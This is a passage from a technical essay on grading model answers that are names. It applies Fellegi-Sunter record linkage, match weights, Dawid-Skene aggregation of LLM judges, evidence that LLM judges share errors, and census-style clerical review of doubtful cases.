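A leading model of late 2026 would probably have an acceptance rate far above Qwen2.5-7B's 8.5%. A larger model recognizes more aliases and has usually been trained on more text in other scripts. Among the models Smith and colleagues tested, F1 rose from 92–94% for those released in early 2023 to 98–99% for the best of late 2025. Sarvam-M also did much better than Qwen2.5-7B on Devanagari names.

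But newer models do not always make fewer errors of both kinds. GPT-4o had a higher F1 than GPT-5.2 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed about nine times as many matches as GPT-4o with the same prompt. Models differ largely in how readily they accept a pair as a match. Developers can change this unintentionally between versions, so an evaluator who switches to a better judge may still need a new threshold.

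The mistake over small date differences has lasted longest, from the models that Smith and colleagues tested to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in late 2026. Graders that compare only names mostly avoid it because they see no dates. Missed matches across scripts are a greater risk for graders, but there is little evidence on current models. Huyut's clearest evidence on these misses concerns the screening software, and the LLMs judged only the names that the software had already flagged.

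Memorization may also inflate the models' scores on sanctions records. Most of the lists are public, and Smith and colleagues could not rule out that the LLMs had seen them in training. A model trained on text that spells a sanctioned politician's name three ways may do well on that politician's records and still fail on an obscure person whose name appears in only one source.

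## Probabilistic matching: weighing evidence and leaving a doubtful middle

A string score or an LLM's margin can rank pairs of names, but the evaluator still has to choose a threshold. Probabilistic record linkage measures how strongly each piece of evidence favours a match and adds the results into one score. It accepts pairs with high scores, rejects pairs with low ones, and leaves the rest for a person to decide.

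### Linking births to marriages

The method comes from a Canadian study of whether hereditary disease affected how many children a couple had. In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues describe how they used a computer to search 114,471 marriage records for the parents listed in 34,138 British Columbia birth records.

The computer converted the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name to Soundex codes and compared only records on which both codes agreed. In about half of these comparisons, the two records belonged to the same couple. Even when the records were correctly matched, about 10% of the links to live births contained some discrepancy, such as a different birthplace or initial, so no single item was enough to decide a match.

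Newcombe and colleagues therefore weighted each item by how often it agreed in genuine pairs and how often it agreed by chance. If two records both list British Columbia as the birthplace of husband and wife, that is little evidence of a match, but if both list Switzerland for him and New Zealand for her, they almost certainly describe the same couple.

For pairs whose total score was close to zero, they compared the full Christian names on the original registration forms. The computer found about 98.3% of the genuine links, and 0.7% of its links were spurious. Using ages reduced spurious links caused by too little identifying information from 1.2% to 0.2% of cases.

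### Match weights

Record linkage now describes each comparison with two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance of seeing a given result, such as "surname agrees", when the two records are a true match.
- *u* is the chance of seeing the same result when they are not.

The match weight, log₂(*m*/*u*), is positive if the result is more common among true matches and negative if the result is more common among non-matches. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program Splink, describes *m* as mainly a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence.

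Suppose one record describes Jonathan Mercer, born in 1961, and another describes Jonathon Mercer, born in 1962. With invented but plausible probabilities, the calculation is:

| Comparison | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 |
| First name agrees or nearly agrees | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | +4.17 |
| Birth year disagrees | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −5.61 |
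| **Total** | | | **34.9** | **+5.13** |

The ratios multiply, so the weights add. Together, the three results are about 35 times as likely if the records describe one man as if they describe two.

That is not yet the probability of a match, which also depends on how likely a match was before anyone compared the records:

odds after comparison = odds before comparison × *m*/*u*

If the Mercer pair came from two large files in which about one pair in 1,000 is a match, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The evidence from the comparison raises them to 0.035 to 1, a probability of about 3%. If the prior odds are even, the same evidence gives a probability of about 97%.

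### Two thresholds and three outcomes

Ten years after the Canadian study, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned the method into a formal decision rule. It has three outcomes: link, non-link and possible link. The user sets two limits, one on the share of non-matches that the rule may link and the other on the share of true matches that it may reject. The rule then works as follows:

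1. List every possible pattern of agreements and disagreements, with its *m* and *u*.
2. Sort the patterns by *m*/*u*, highest first.
3. Starting at the top, link each pattern until the total of *u* reaches the limit on false matches.
4. Starting at the bottom, reject each pattern until the total of *m* reaches the limit on missed matches.
5. Call everything in between a possible link.

The three fields in the Mercer example can agree or disagree in eight patterns. Suppose birth years agree in 98% of true matches and 2% of non-matches, and the user allows false matches in 0.02% of non-matches and missed matches in 0.1% of true matches.

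| Surname | First name | Birth year | Share of true matches (*m*) | Share of non-matches (*u*) | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | 83.79% | 0.001% | +16.4 | Link |
| Agrees | Differs | Agrees | 9.31% | 0.019% | +8.9 | Link |
| Differs | Agrees | Agrees | 4.41% | 0.099% | +5.5 | Possible link |
| Agrees | Agrees | Differs | 1.71% | 0.049% | +5.1 | Possible link |
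| Differs | Differs | Agrees | 0.49% | 1.881% | −1.9 | Possible link |
| Agrees | Differs | Differs | 0.19% | 0.931% | −2.3 | Possible link |
| Differs | Agrees | Differs | 0.09% | 4.851% | −5.8 | Non-link |
| Differs | Differs | Differs | 0.01% | 92.169% | −13.2 | Non-link |

The Mercers are a possible link. Altogether, people would have to review 6.8% of the true matches and about 3% of the non-matches.

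Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same comparisons and the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided. The rule links patterns with the highest *m*/*u* first because they yield more true matches for each false match allowed. It starts from the lowest *m*/*u* when rejecting pairs, since those patterns rule out more non-matches for each true match missed. If an error limit is reached partway through a pattern, the rule decides a random share of the pairs with that pattern.

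The guarantee depends on knowing the true *m* and *u* of every pattern, but it does not require the fields to be independent. Fellegi and Sunter introduced the assumption of independence later, as a shortcut, because the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of fields. Ten fields that can each agree or disagree produce 1,024 patterns, but if the fields are independent, ten values of *m* and ten of *u* are enough to calculate *m* and *u* for every pattern.

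The theorem also holds for any prior odds, because the limits are set separately for matches and non-matches. But the prior odds greatly affect the result. With 1,000 true matches and a million non-matches, the rule in the table makes 931 correct links and 200 false ones, and sends about 29,700 pairs to reviewers. With 1,000 of each, it would make the same 931 correct links and probably no false ones, and would send about 98 pairs to reviewers.

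### What changes when a question comes first

In a question-answering test, the grader compares one candidate answer with one gold answer instead of searching a large file for a match. The candidate comes from a model that was asked to name the same entity. If the model answers half of the questions correctly, the prior odds of a match are even. The Mercer evidence, which was weak in a large file, would then be fairly strong.

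But the question also makes accidental agreement more likely. "Bach" is a rare surname in most populations, so agreement on it would normally add a large weight. However, if a question asks which composer people called "the London Bach", the gold answer is "Johann Christian Bach" and many wrong answers will be "Johann Sebastian Bach". Agreement on "Johann" or "Bach" is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct. For grading, *u* should be the chance of agreement among wrong answers to the same sort of question, which can't be estimated from a census or telephone directory.

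A grader that set the prior odds from each model's accuracy might unfairly accept "M. Sugeno" from a strong model and reject the same answer from a weak one. An evaluator can avoid this by applying the same match-weight thresholds to every model, as Fellegi and Sunter's rule would. The weaker model's accepted answers will still include a higher share of false matches.

### Estimating *m* and *u* without labels

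If people have already labelled a sample of pairs, calculating *m* and *u* only requires counting. Without labels, *u* is easier to estimate than *m*. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* recommends pairing records at random and counting how often each field agrees, since nearly all random pairs are non-matches.

To estimate *m*, Splink uses expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing which pairs match and updating the probabilities. Winkler (2000), in *Using the EM Algorithm for Weight Computation in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, sets out the steps for fields that either agree or disagree:

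1. Guess *m* and *u* for each field, and guess the share of all pairs that match.
2. Use these guesses to calculate the match probability of every pair.
3. Count each pair as a fraction of a match. The new *m* for a field is the sum of the match probabilities of the pairs that agree on that field, divided by the sum for all pairs. Calculate *u* in the same way from the non-match probabilities.
4. Set the new share of matches to the average match probability, and return to step 2 until the figures settle.

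At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, for example, the Mercer pair counts as 0.034 of a match and 0.966 of a non-match.

This can work without labels because true matches tend to agree on several fields at once. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough. An analyst can count seven proportions, such as how often all three fields agree, and use them to solve for seven unknowns: three values of *m*, three of *u*, and the number of true matches. They warned that the estimates can vary a lot when the files are small. Winkler advises trying several starting guesses, because different ones can lead to different answers.

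In its tutorial, Splink estimates that 1,000 fictional records contain about 1,489 matching pairs, or one in every 336 possible pairs. This estimate depends partly on the user's guess that a few strict rules find 70% of the matches. Splink then estimates *m* for birth dates, cities and email addresses from pairs with identical names, and *m* for names from pairs with identical birth dates.

A more serious risk is that the procedure finds the wrong two groups. It divides the pairs in a way that explains which fields agree together, but the resulting groups may not be matches and non-matches. Winkler reports in *Matching and Record Linkage* that it tended to divide census pairs into those with the same address and those without, which put husbands and wives in the same group as true matches. Allowing a third group, for different people at the same address, helped.

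Something similar could happen with graders. If long answers make string comparison and LLM judges fail together, the procedure might separate long answers from short ones. Random pairing would also distort the estimate of *u*. If an evaluator paired each gold answer with a reply to another question, most comparisons would be between unrelated names like "Michio Sugeno" and "Canberra". Such pairs almost never agree, so the estimate would be far too low for real wrong answers.

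### Rare names and near matches

Newcombe and colleagues gave rare values more weight by using a simple approximation. Suppose a fraction *p* of people have a certain birthplace. The two records of one person will both show it about *p* of the time, and the records of two unrelated people will both show it about *p*² of the time. The weight for agreement is therefore

log₂ *p* − log₂ *p*² = −log₂ *p*

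Agreement on a birthplace shared by half the population adds 1 to the score, and agreement on one shared by 1 person in 1,000 adds about 10. Surnames work the same way. In Winkler's example, agreement on "Vijayan" should count for more than agreement on "Smith" where Vijayan is the rarer name.

Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* notes that "Mohammed Khan" is more common than the separate frequencies of "Mohammed" and "Khan" suggest, so the program can use the frequency of the full name. When two spellings differ slightly, it uses the frequency of the more common one. Users can also set a minimum frequency, such as one in 1,000. Without one, two records that share the misspelling "Siohban" would get a very large match weight, although each probably refers to someone named Siobhan.

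The frequencies must come from the right population. Winkler warns that "George Jones, Inc" might occur once on each of two short lists of companies and still be the name of more than one company in the city. Similarly, a name that occurs only once among a test's gold answers may still be common elsewhere.

Names that nearly agree need their own weight, because spellings often differ in true matches. In *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model*, Winkler divided the Jaro-Winkler similarity scale into narrow bands and measured *m*/*u* for each, using US census trial pairs whose true status was known. The table shows some of the weights from St Louis.

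| Jaro-Winkler similarity | Weight for first name | Weight for last name |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 to 1.00 | +4.62 | +1.35 |
| 0.88 to 0.90 | +3.46 | +1.08 |
| 0.78 to 0.80 | +0.83 | −1.49 |
| 0.70 to 0.72 | −1.02 | −4.18 |
| 0.60 to 0.62 | −4.52 | −5.35 |

A similarity of about 0.8 was slight evidence for a match in first names but evidence against one in last names, so a single cutoff would have worked badly for one of them. Agreement on last names also added little evidence for a match, probably because the program compared people from the same few blocks, many of whom were relatives. Questions about families or dynasties would make surnames less informative in the same way.

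Giving credit for partial agreement greatly reduced the number of pairs that clerks had to review. In St Louis, a program that recognised only exact agreement left them 2,061 pairs. Adding string comparison reduced this to 736. The full method reduced it to 146. It also estimated its probabilities by expectation-maximisation, gave rare names more weight and adjusted for some dependence between fields. All three programs kept false matches at or close to 0.2%.

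The gains were also large in a bigger project, the mailing list for the US Census of Agriculture. In 1987, a team of clerks and a program with improvised rules found that 14.1% of the records were duplicates. In 1992, software based on Fellegi and Sunter's model helped clerks find 20.9%, and their working time fell from 14,000 hours to 6,500. Part of the improvement probably came from better handling of typing errors, which the new software also included.

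### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding weights is correct only if the fields are independent both among true matches and among non-matches. An error in one field of a true match must not make an error in another more likely, and a chance agreement on one field of a non-match must not make agreement on another more likely.

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth field to the Mercer example, "Soundex code of the surname agrees", with about the same *m* and *u* as the surname itself. Identical surnames always have identical Soundex codes, so the new field provides no information. But the program would multiply the ratio by 95 again, raising it from 35 to about 3,300. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the match probability would rise from 3% to 77%.

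In real data, one field rarely duplicates another exactly, but many fields contain overlapping information. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives the examples of city and postcode, and of first name and gender. Fellegi and Sunter believed the method would still link records well despite such overlaps if the files contained enough identifying information. Winkler later reported that dependence between fields was moderate among true matches but dramatic among non-matches, again because of relatives living together.

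Both views can be right, because dependence affects probabilities more than rankings. Winkler found that a method that assumed independence usually made reasonably good decisions, but its estimated probabilities were far from the truth. Donald Rubin and Thomas Belin later developed a separate way to estimate the rate of false matches. A grader with the same weakness might rank answers sensibly but report 99.9% confidence when it should report 90%.

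### Treating graders as fields

An evaluator could apply match weights to grading by treating each automatic check as a field. The fields might be whether the candidate answer is on an alias list, its string similarity to the gold answer, and an LLM judge's verdict. For each field, *m* is the share of correct answers that produce a given result, and *u* is the share of incorrect answers that do.

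This is a proposal, but existing measurements can show how it would work. On the labelled EVOUNA answers, Feng and colleagues found that containment accepted 71.6% of correct answers and 5.8% of incorrect ones, and that the right-or-wrong LLM judge accepted 80.2% and 2.7%. If the two graders' errors were independent, the four possible results would have these weights:

| Contains a gold answer | Judge's verdict | *m*/*u* | Match weight | Probability correct if the model gets 50% right | Probability correct if the model gets 5% right |
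|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Accept | 367 | +8.5 | 99.7% | 95% |
| No | Accept | 9.0 | +3.2 | 90% | 32% |
| Yes | Reject | 2.5 | +1.3 | 72% | 12% |
| No | Reject | 0.06 | −4.0 | 6% | 0.3% |

The two graders disagree on the answers in the second and third rows, which form the doubtful middle. An evaluator who used the judge alone would count every answer in the second row as correct. For a model that gets only 5% of questions right, about two thirds of those answers would be false matches.

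A grader's "yes" and "no" can also carry very different weights. In the same sample, exact match accepted 17.9% of correct answers and 1.0% of incorrect ones. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 18, but a rejection multiplies them by 0.83, so a failed exact match is almost no evidence that an answer is wrong.

The independence assumption is doubtful here because containment and the judge both rely on the gold list, so a wrong or outdated gold answer would cause errors in both. An alias list and a string score also overlap. When an answer repeats the gold answer exactly, both fields agree, and adding their weights would count one fact twice.

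Bare names also provide less evidence than the method normally needs. Splink's developers say it is not designed for a table that contains only a column of company names. Splitting a person's name into first name and surname creates more fields but adds no new information about the person.

Splink tests for "unlinkable" records by comparing each record with itself. If even this perfect agreement scores below the threshold, the record contains too little information to link to anything, as with a record containing only the name "John Smith". The same test might be useful for gold answers in grading. If an answer of "Khalid Mehmood" would not be convincing even when it matched the gold answer exactly, the gold answer needs a father's name, a date or some other detail.

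### Judges as fallible raters

An evaluator with several LLM judges can combine their verdicts using a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for human raters. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes it, the model estimates how common each grade is and gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the judge assigns each grade to answers with a given true grade. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent among answers with the same true grade.

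If the only grades are correct and incorrect, the confusion matrix reduces to the judge's sensitivity and specificity. An acceptance then has the weight

log₂ [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

and a rejection has the weight

log₂ [(1 − sensitivity) / specificity]

These are match weights, where *m* is sensitivity and *u* is 1 − specificity. With two grades, Dawid and Skene's model is the same as Fellegi and Sunter's model with independent fields, with judges in place of names and birth dates. Expectation-maximisation can estimate both models without labels.

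The model can improve on a majority vote, which counts all verdicts equally, because it gives them different weights. In the French medical test, GPT-5.1 accepted 32% of the answers that the physician accepted and about 4% of the rest. Its acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 7.5, while its rejection multiplies them by 0.71, a much smaller change.

Agreement between judges is strong evidence if the judges are independent. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. One acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and three multiply them by 729. If the prior odds are even, an answer that all three accept is 99.9% likely to be correct. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the second and third verdicts add no information, and the probability stays at 90%.

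### Evidence that LLM judges share errors

Researchers have tried Dawid and Skene's model on LLM judges, with disappointing results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on language inference, mainly deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people gave labels, and the majority label counted as correct.

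On the main dataset, a majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Dawid and Skene's model did slightly worse, at 70.7%. On another dataset, the model did slightly better than the vote, at 89.5% against 88.7%, but the best single judge beat both with 91.2%.

Kohli's explanation is that the judges fail on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

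*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli's tasks probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Most questions whose answer is a name are less ambiguous.

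Stronger judges don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies. On a benchmark with known answers, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

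Adding weaker judges can help a little, but the most independent panel is not always the most accurate. Six leading models, including GPT, Claude and Grok, were worth 1.9 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five small open models produced a mixed panel that was worth 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok alone did better, at 93.3%, but on a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%.

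Asking one judge several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing different judges also helped less than would be expected if their errors were independent.

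A different kind of grader may not be independent of an LLM either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper type of grader was confidently wrong about how well a text met a criterion. LLM judges gave the same answer as that grader in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), against 50.3% expected by chance. The cases were the cheaper grader's most confident errors, so the figure doesn't describe errors in general. Some cases may also have been mislabeled, which would make all the graders look wrong together.

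None of these experiments tested name matching, but judges could easily share errors there. If three models have never seen an obscure pseudonym, all three will probably reject it. If one judge treats "Hyun Won Chung" as a typing error for "Hyung Won Chung", the others probably will too.

Estimating error rates without labels could make matters worse. Suppose three LLM judges wrongly reject many obscure aliases that an alias list correctly accepts. Expectation-maximisation estimates the grades that best explain the pattern of votes, so it will tend to favour the three judges because they agree. It will then count the list's correct acceptances as false matches and give the list less weight.

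Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure accuracy and find shared errors before choosing how to combine the votes. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose between majority voting and more specialised rules, majority voting won on all eight factuality datasets. More elaborate weighting may therefore add little for factual questions.

With trusted labels, an evaluator could also drop the independence assumption. Fellegi and Sunter's theorem applies to whole patterns, so the evaluator could treat the votes of three judges as a single field with four values, from no acceptances to three, and measure *m* and *u* for each value directly. Unanimous votes would then get the right weight, even if the judges are nearly identical.

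The drawback is that each pattern needs its own labelled examples. Combining the four vote counts with containment gives eight patterns, so 400 labelled answers would average 50 per pattern. But most answers would fall into the two patterns on which every grader agrees, leaving few for the patterns where the evaluator is least sure of the weights.

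## Human review of doubtful cases

Fellegi and Sunter's rule leaves the pairs between its two thresholds for people to decide. Statistical offices call this clerical review, and census offices have described in detail how they do it. An evaluator can use much the same procedure when automatic graders disagree about an answer.

### How a census office reviews pairs

After a census of England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a separate survey of some areas and matches its records to the census to estimate how many people the census missed. Shipsey and Edwards (2021) explain in *Quality Control and Quality Assurance Strategy for 2021 Census* that a missed match makes the population estimate too high, because one person is counted as two, and a false match makes it too low. For 2021, the ONS wanted precision of at least 99.90% and sensitivity of at least 99.75%. Its automatic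 methods had reached only about 90% sensitivity on 2011 census data, so it also employed 50 clerical matchers.

A program made about 95% of the final matches between people without help. The matchers received the rest:

- pairs with a high match weight that no fixed matching rule had accepted, because even the highest scores included a few false matches
- conflicts, such as one census record that matched two survey records
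- pairs found by three matching rules that made too many false matches
- households that matched although some of the people in them did not, and the reverse
- every survey record that still had no match, together with its 15 likeliest census records.

A matcher could look beyond the main details of the two records to other addresses, occupations, the rest of the household and an image of any paper form. Shipsey and Edwards say no "cast-iron rules" can tell a matcher what to decide, because if such rules existed, a program could apply them. Matchers in a 2020 rehearsal were instead trained with worked examples and given a flow chart for deciding when to ask an expert and a spreadsheet of foreign names.

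Many decisions were subjective, so ONS had every pair reviewed twice and sought a third opinion if the two decisions differed. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the majority decision is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, and about one pair in ten needs a third opinion. Experts also rechecked about 15% of the matches the matchers made, and could overturn a decision and give the matcher more training.

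Sometimes the records don't contain enough information. In the 2000 US census, according to the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewers visited households to collect what was missing, and clerks then reviewed the records again. If there still wasn't enough evidence, the clerks coded the record "unresolved", and the Census Bureau estimated its status from similar records.

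### How often reviewers make mistakes

ONS checked samples of the finished matches between people:

| How the match was made | Matches | Sample checked | False matches in sample | Estimated false matches in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 425,859 | 20,000 | 1 | 21 |
| By clerical review | 22,527 | 2,000 | 13 | 146 |

Clerical review produced 5% of the matches but about 87% of the false matches. The reviewers received the pairs that the program could not settle, so their higher error rate isn't evidence that people are worse at matching than programs.

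To find missed matches, the office took 800 of the 12,221 survey records still unmatched and had matchers search the whole census for each. They found 12 matches, which implies about 184 among all 12,221.

A second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake, so the office also ran a check that did not depend on its matchers' judgment. It linked the census and the survey by health service number for people with certain birthdays. The main process had missed only three of the resulting 5,528 matches.

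Other offices have found more problems. Scotland's Census found in 2022 that its reviewers had missed some true matches, and it added more review steps. In the United States, *Evaluation of Matching Error* estimated that matching errors raised the population estimate for 2000 by about 484,000, with a standard error of about 93,000. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which oversees the US Census Bureau, found that in the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey the bureau checked clerical matching in fewer areas than planned and did not always review flagged cases. The Census Project's *Inspector General Questions Validity of 2020 Census Post-Enumeration Survey* (2025) reports that the bureau disputed the inspector general's conclusions but agreed it could strengthen future surveys.

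An annex to Shipsey and Edwards' paper suggests some reasons why reviewers go wrong. Researchers watched five matchers for a full day during the 2020 rehearsal. Some had forgotten parts of their training, and one type of matching suffered because matchers misunderstood the question on the screen. Several grew tired after lunch. On one task the matchers rarely used the "send to expert" button, even when the observers thought they should have, so a reviewer's own sense of doubt is not a reliable safeguard.

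The matchers' average speeds ranged from about 18 to 54 cases an hour, partly because they had different tasks. At those speeds, one person would need roughly two to six hours to review 100 doubtful answers.

### Settling doubtful pairs is not measuring error

Clerical review has two uses, which people often confuse. Reviewers can settle doubtful pairs, which improves the final result. They can also check a random sample of all pairs, including those nobody doubted, to estimate how many errors the result contains.

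Suppose two LLM judges grade 1,000 answers and disagree on 100. A person settles those 100 correctly and finds that the first judge was wrong on 50 of them. The table shows two situations that would look identical to this reviewer.

| | Answers | Wrong grades from the first judge, situation A | Wrong grades from the first judge, situation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Judges agree | 900 | 5 | 60 |
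| **Errors left after review** | | **5** | **60** |

The reviewer sees the same 100 answers in both situations, so reviewing them more carefully cannot show whether 5 errors remain or 60. The 50 errors found are also a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere, because the reviewer saw only the hardest answers. But a random sample of 90 of the other 900 answers would contain an average of 0.5 errors in situation A and 6 in situation B.

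Both kinds of sample appear in the English census. During tuning, Shipsey and Edwards planned to have matchers search for 800 unmatched records, correct any missed matches, adjust the program and draw 800 new records. They would repeat this until a sample contained no more than 18 missed matches. In the final check, they would leave the matching decisions unchanged because the purpose was to measure the finished result.

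The sample also has to cover both kinds of error. *Clerical Review of Census Duplicates* (Byrne, Beaghen and Mulry, 2002) describes how US analysts examined pairs that a program had identified as duplicates. Checking accepted pairs reveals false matches, but finding missed matches requires a sample of rejected pairs too. An evaluator therefore needs to sample both accepted and rejected answers, including answers on which every grader agreed.

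### Which answers to send to a person

Census statisticians decide which pairs to review by comparing two automatic methods. The table shows Shipsey and Edwards' plan, with the number of pairs from the 2011 data.

| Match weight | Fixed rules accept | Fixed rules do not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Above upper threshold | 306,085: accept | 185: review all |
| Between thresholds | 221,430: accept, check a sample | 66,637: clerical review |
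| Below lower threshold | 3,109: review all | 49,490,693: reject |

The two methods directly contradict each other on only 3,294 pairs, few enough for people to check them all. Low scores are also a useful warning that a match may be false. Among pairs the rules accepted, the researchers found seven false matches in 15,824 with scores near the lower threshold, and one in about 205,000 with scores near the upper threshold.

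An evaluator can flag a case for human review when string matching and the LLM judge disagree. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) describes a question about which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The gold answer was "Hermann Müller", and a model gave that name in a full sentence. The judge, Mistral 7B, rejected the answer and wrongly explained that the foreign minister was Gustav Stresemann. Checking whether the model's answer contained the gold answer would have flagged the contradiction. When a judge instead accepts a name that looks nothing like the gold answer, the name could be a correct pseudonym or a false match.

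Feng and colleagues' error rates for containment and a right-or-wrong judge give a rough estimate of the reviewers' workload. If half of 1,000 answers are correct and the two graders err independently, they would disagree on about 226 answers, including about 84 of the 113 that the judge gets wrong. Reviewing the disagreements would probably catch fewer errors in practice, because both graders rely on the same gold list.

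**Disagreement between judges.** Hossain and colleagues report average error correlations of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading judge and a small open one. These figures and the judges' average accuracies allow an estimate of what a second judge would catch:

| Second judge | Pairs on which the two judges disagree | Share of the first judge's errors among them |
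|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 11% | 52% |
| A small open model | 35% | 57% |

The small model's errors are far more independent, but it makes so many that people would have to review three times as many pairs to catch slightly more of the leading judge's errors. These figures come from a task of choosing the better of two replies, so the percentages for names could be quite different.

**Unstable repeated verdicts.** If a judge changes its grade when asked again, a person should probably review the answer. This check catches few errors, though, because judges mostly repeat their mistakes, as Feng and colleagues' results suggest. Checks based on confidence can also miss errors, because a judge can be confident in a wrong grade. Kohli mentions one such method, Trust or Escalate, which uses one model's confidence to decide when to ask a person.

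A few lines of code can flag pairs in which the gold answer is in Latin letters and the candidate answer is in Devanagari. This check doesn't depend on a judge's low confidence or on disagreement between judges, so it can catch mistakes that every judge makes with high confidence. A list of gold names shared by several known people, such as Khalid Mehmood, has the same advantage. If a test has too many flagged answers to review, the evaluator can check a random sample.

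### Calling a third judge instead of a person

Human review is slow, so some evaluators have another LLM settle disagreements. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses two judges and calls a third only when the first two give different grades, then takes the majority grade.

*DAFE*, an earlier version of the paper, tested the method with Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the third. Three graduate students graded the same answers. They saw the gold answers but didn't know which model had written each answer. Their majority grade counted as correct. The table gives each judge's kappa with that grade, averaged over answers from four models.

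| Dataset | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Natural Questions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The combined grade was better than any of the three judges' individual grades on every dataset. The values for TriviaQA are low partly because most of its answers were correct.

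Calling the third judge only when the first two disagree saves money, but it can't improve on asking all three every time, because a third vote can't change the majority once two judges agree. The saving is smaller for question sets on which the first two judges disagree more often. They disagreed on up to 20.3% of answers in TriviaQA and up to 44.3% in FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events.

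FreshQA also produced the largest gains. Badshah and Sajjad measured performance there by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. On answers from Mixtral 8x7B, the three judges scored between 0.70 and 0.78 separately and 0.94 together. A gain this large is possible only if the judges rarely made the same mistake, and their weaknesses did differ. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to require the gold answer's level of detail, while Mistral 7B sometimes ignored the gold answer.

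This method may help less with stronger judges, because their errors overlap more. If the first two judges make the same mistake, they agree, and the answer never goes to the third. One FreshQA question asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The gold answer was 24 November 2024, but an LLM judge accepted 1 January 2023, with the explanation that it matched the information provided. Two judges with equally outdated knowledge could both accept the wrong date.

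Replacing the third judge with a person would not solve this, because that person would see only the disagreements. Adding more judges would not solve it either. In Kohli's main test, nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. A person who reviewed all 681 would still have missed 29 items to which all nine judges gave the same wrong label.

CLEV therefore gets a three-judge vote with less computation, and the results support using it for ordinary English questions. Badshah and Sajjad tested it only in English and did not report separate results for aliases.

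### What reviewers don't know

A reviewer who has never heard of a pseudonym is no more likely to grade it correctly than an LLM judge that has never seen it. Two such reviewers will probably agree on the wrong grade, so the best-of-three rule won't help. Census matchers could look at more of the record or consult the spreadsheet of foreign names, though they found the spreadsheet awkward to use. Reviewers of model answers need a search engine, and names in a particular script should go to someone who reads it.

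Reviewers need to be able to answer "unresolved". An evaluator can then report the score twice, counting all unresolved answers first as wrong and then as right. If 12 answers in a test of 1,000 are unresolved, the two scores differ by 1.2 percentage points. If two models' scores are closer than that, the evaluator should find more evidence before ranking them.

Reviewers should see the question, gold answer and candidate answer, but not the LLM judge's grade or reasons. In Ravideshik and Kejriwal's experiment, LLM judges' ratings sometimes followed another system's verdict, and a visible verdict may influence people too. The judge's explanation could make this worse. For example, Mistral 7B invented a reason for rejecting Hermann Müller that sounds plausible to anyone who doesn't know who held the office in 1919.

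An expert who rechecks a census match knows that a colleague has already accepted it, so the check is less independent than a fresh decision. For grading, it is better to mix accepted and rejected answers and hide the verdicts from the reviewer. The evaluator should also include some answers on which the judges agreed, because a reviewer who knows that every case is disputed may look harder for problems.

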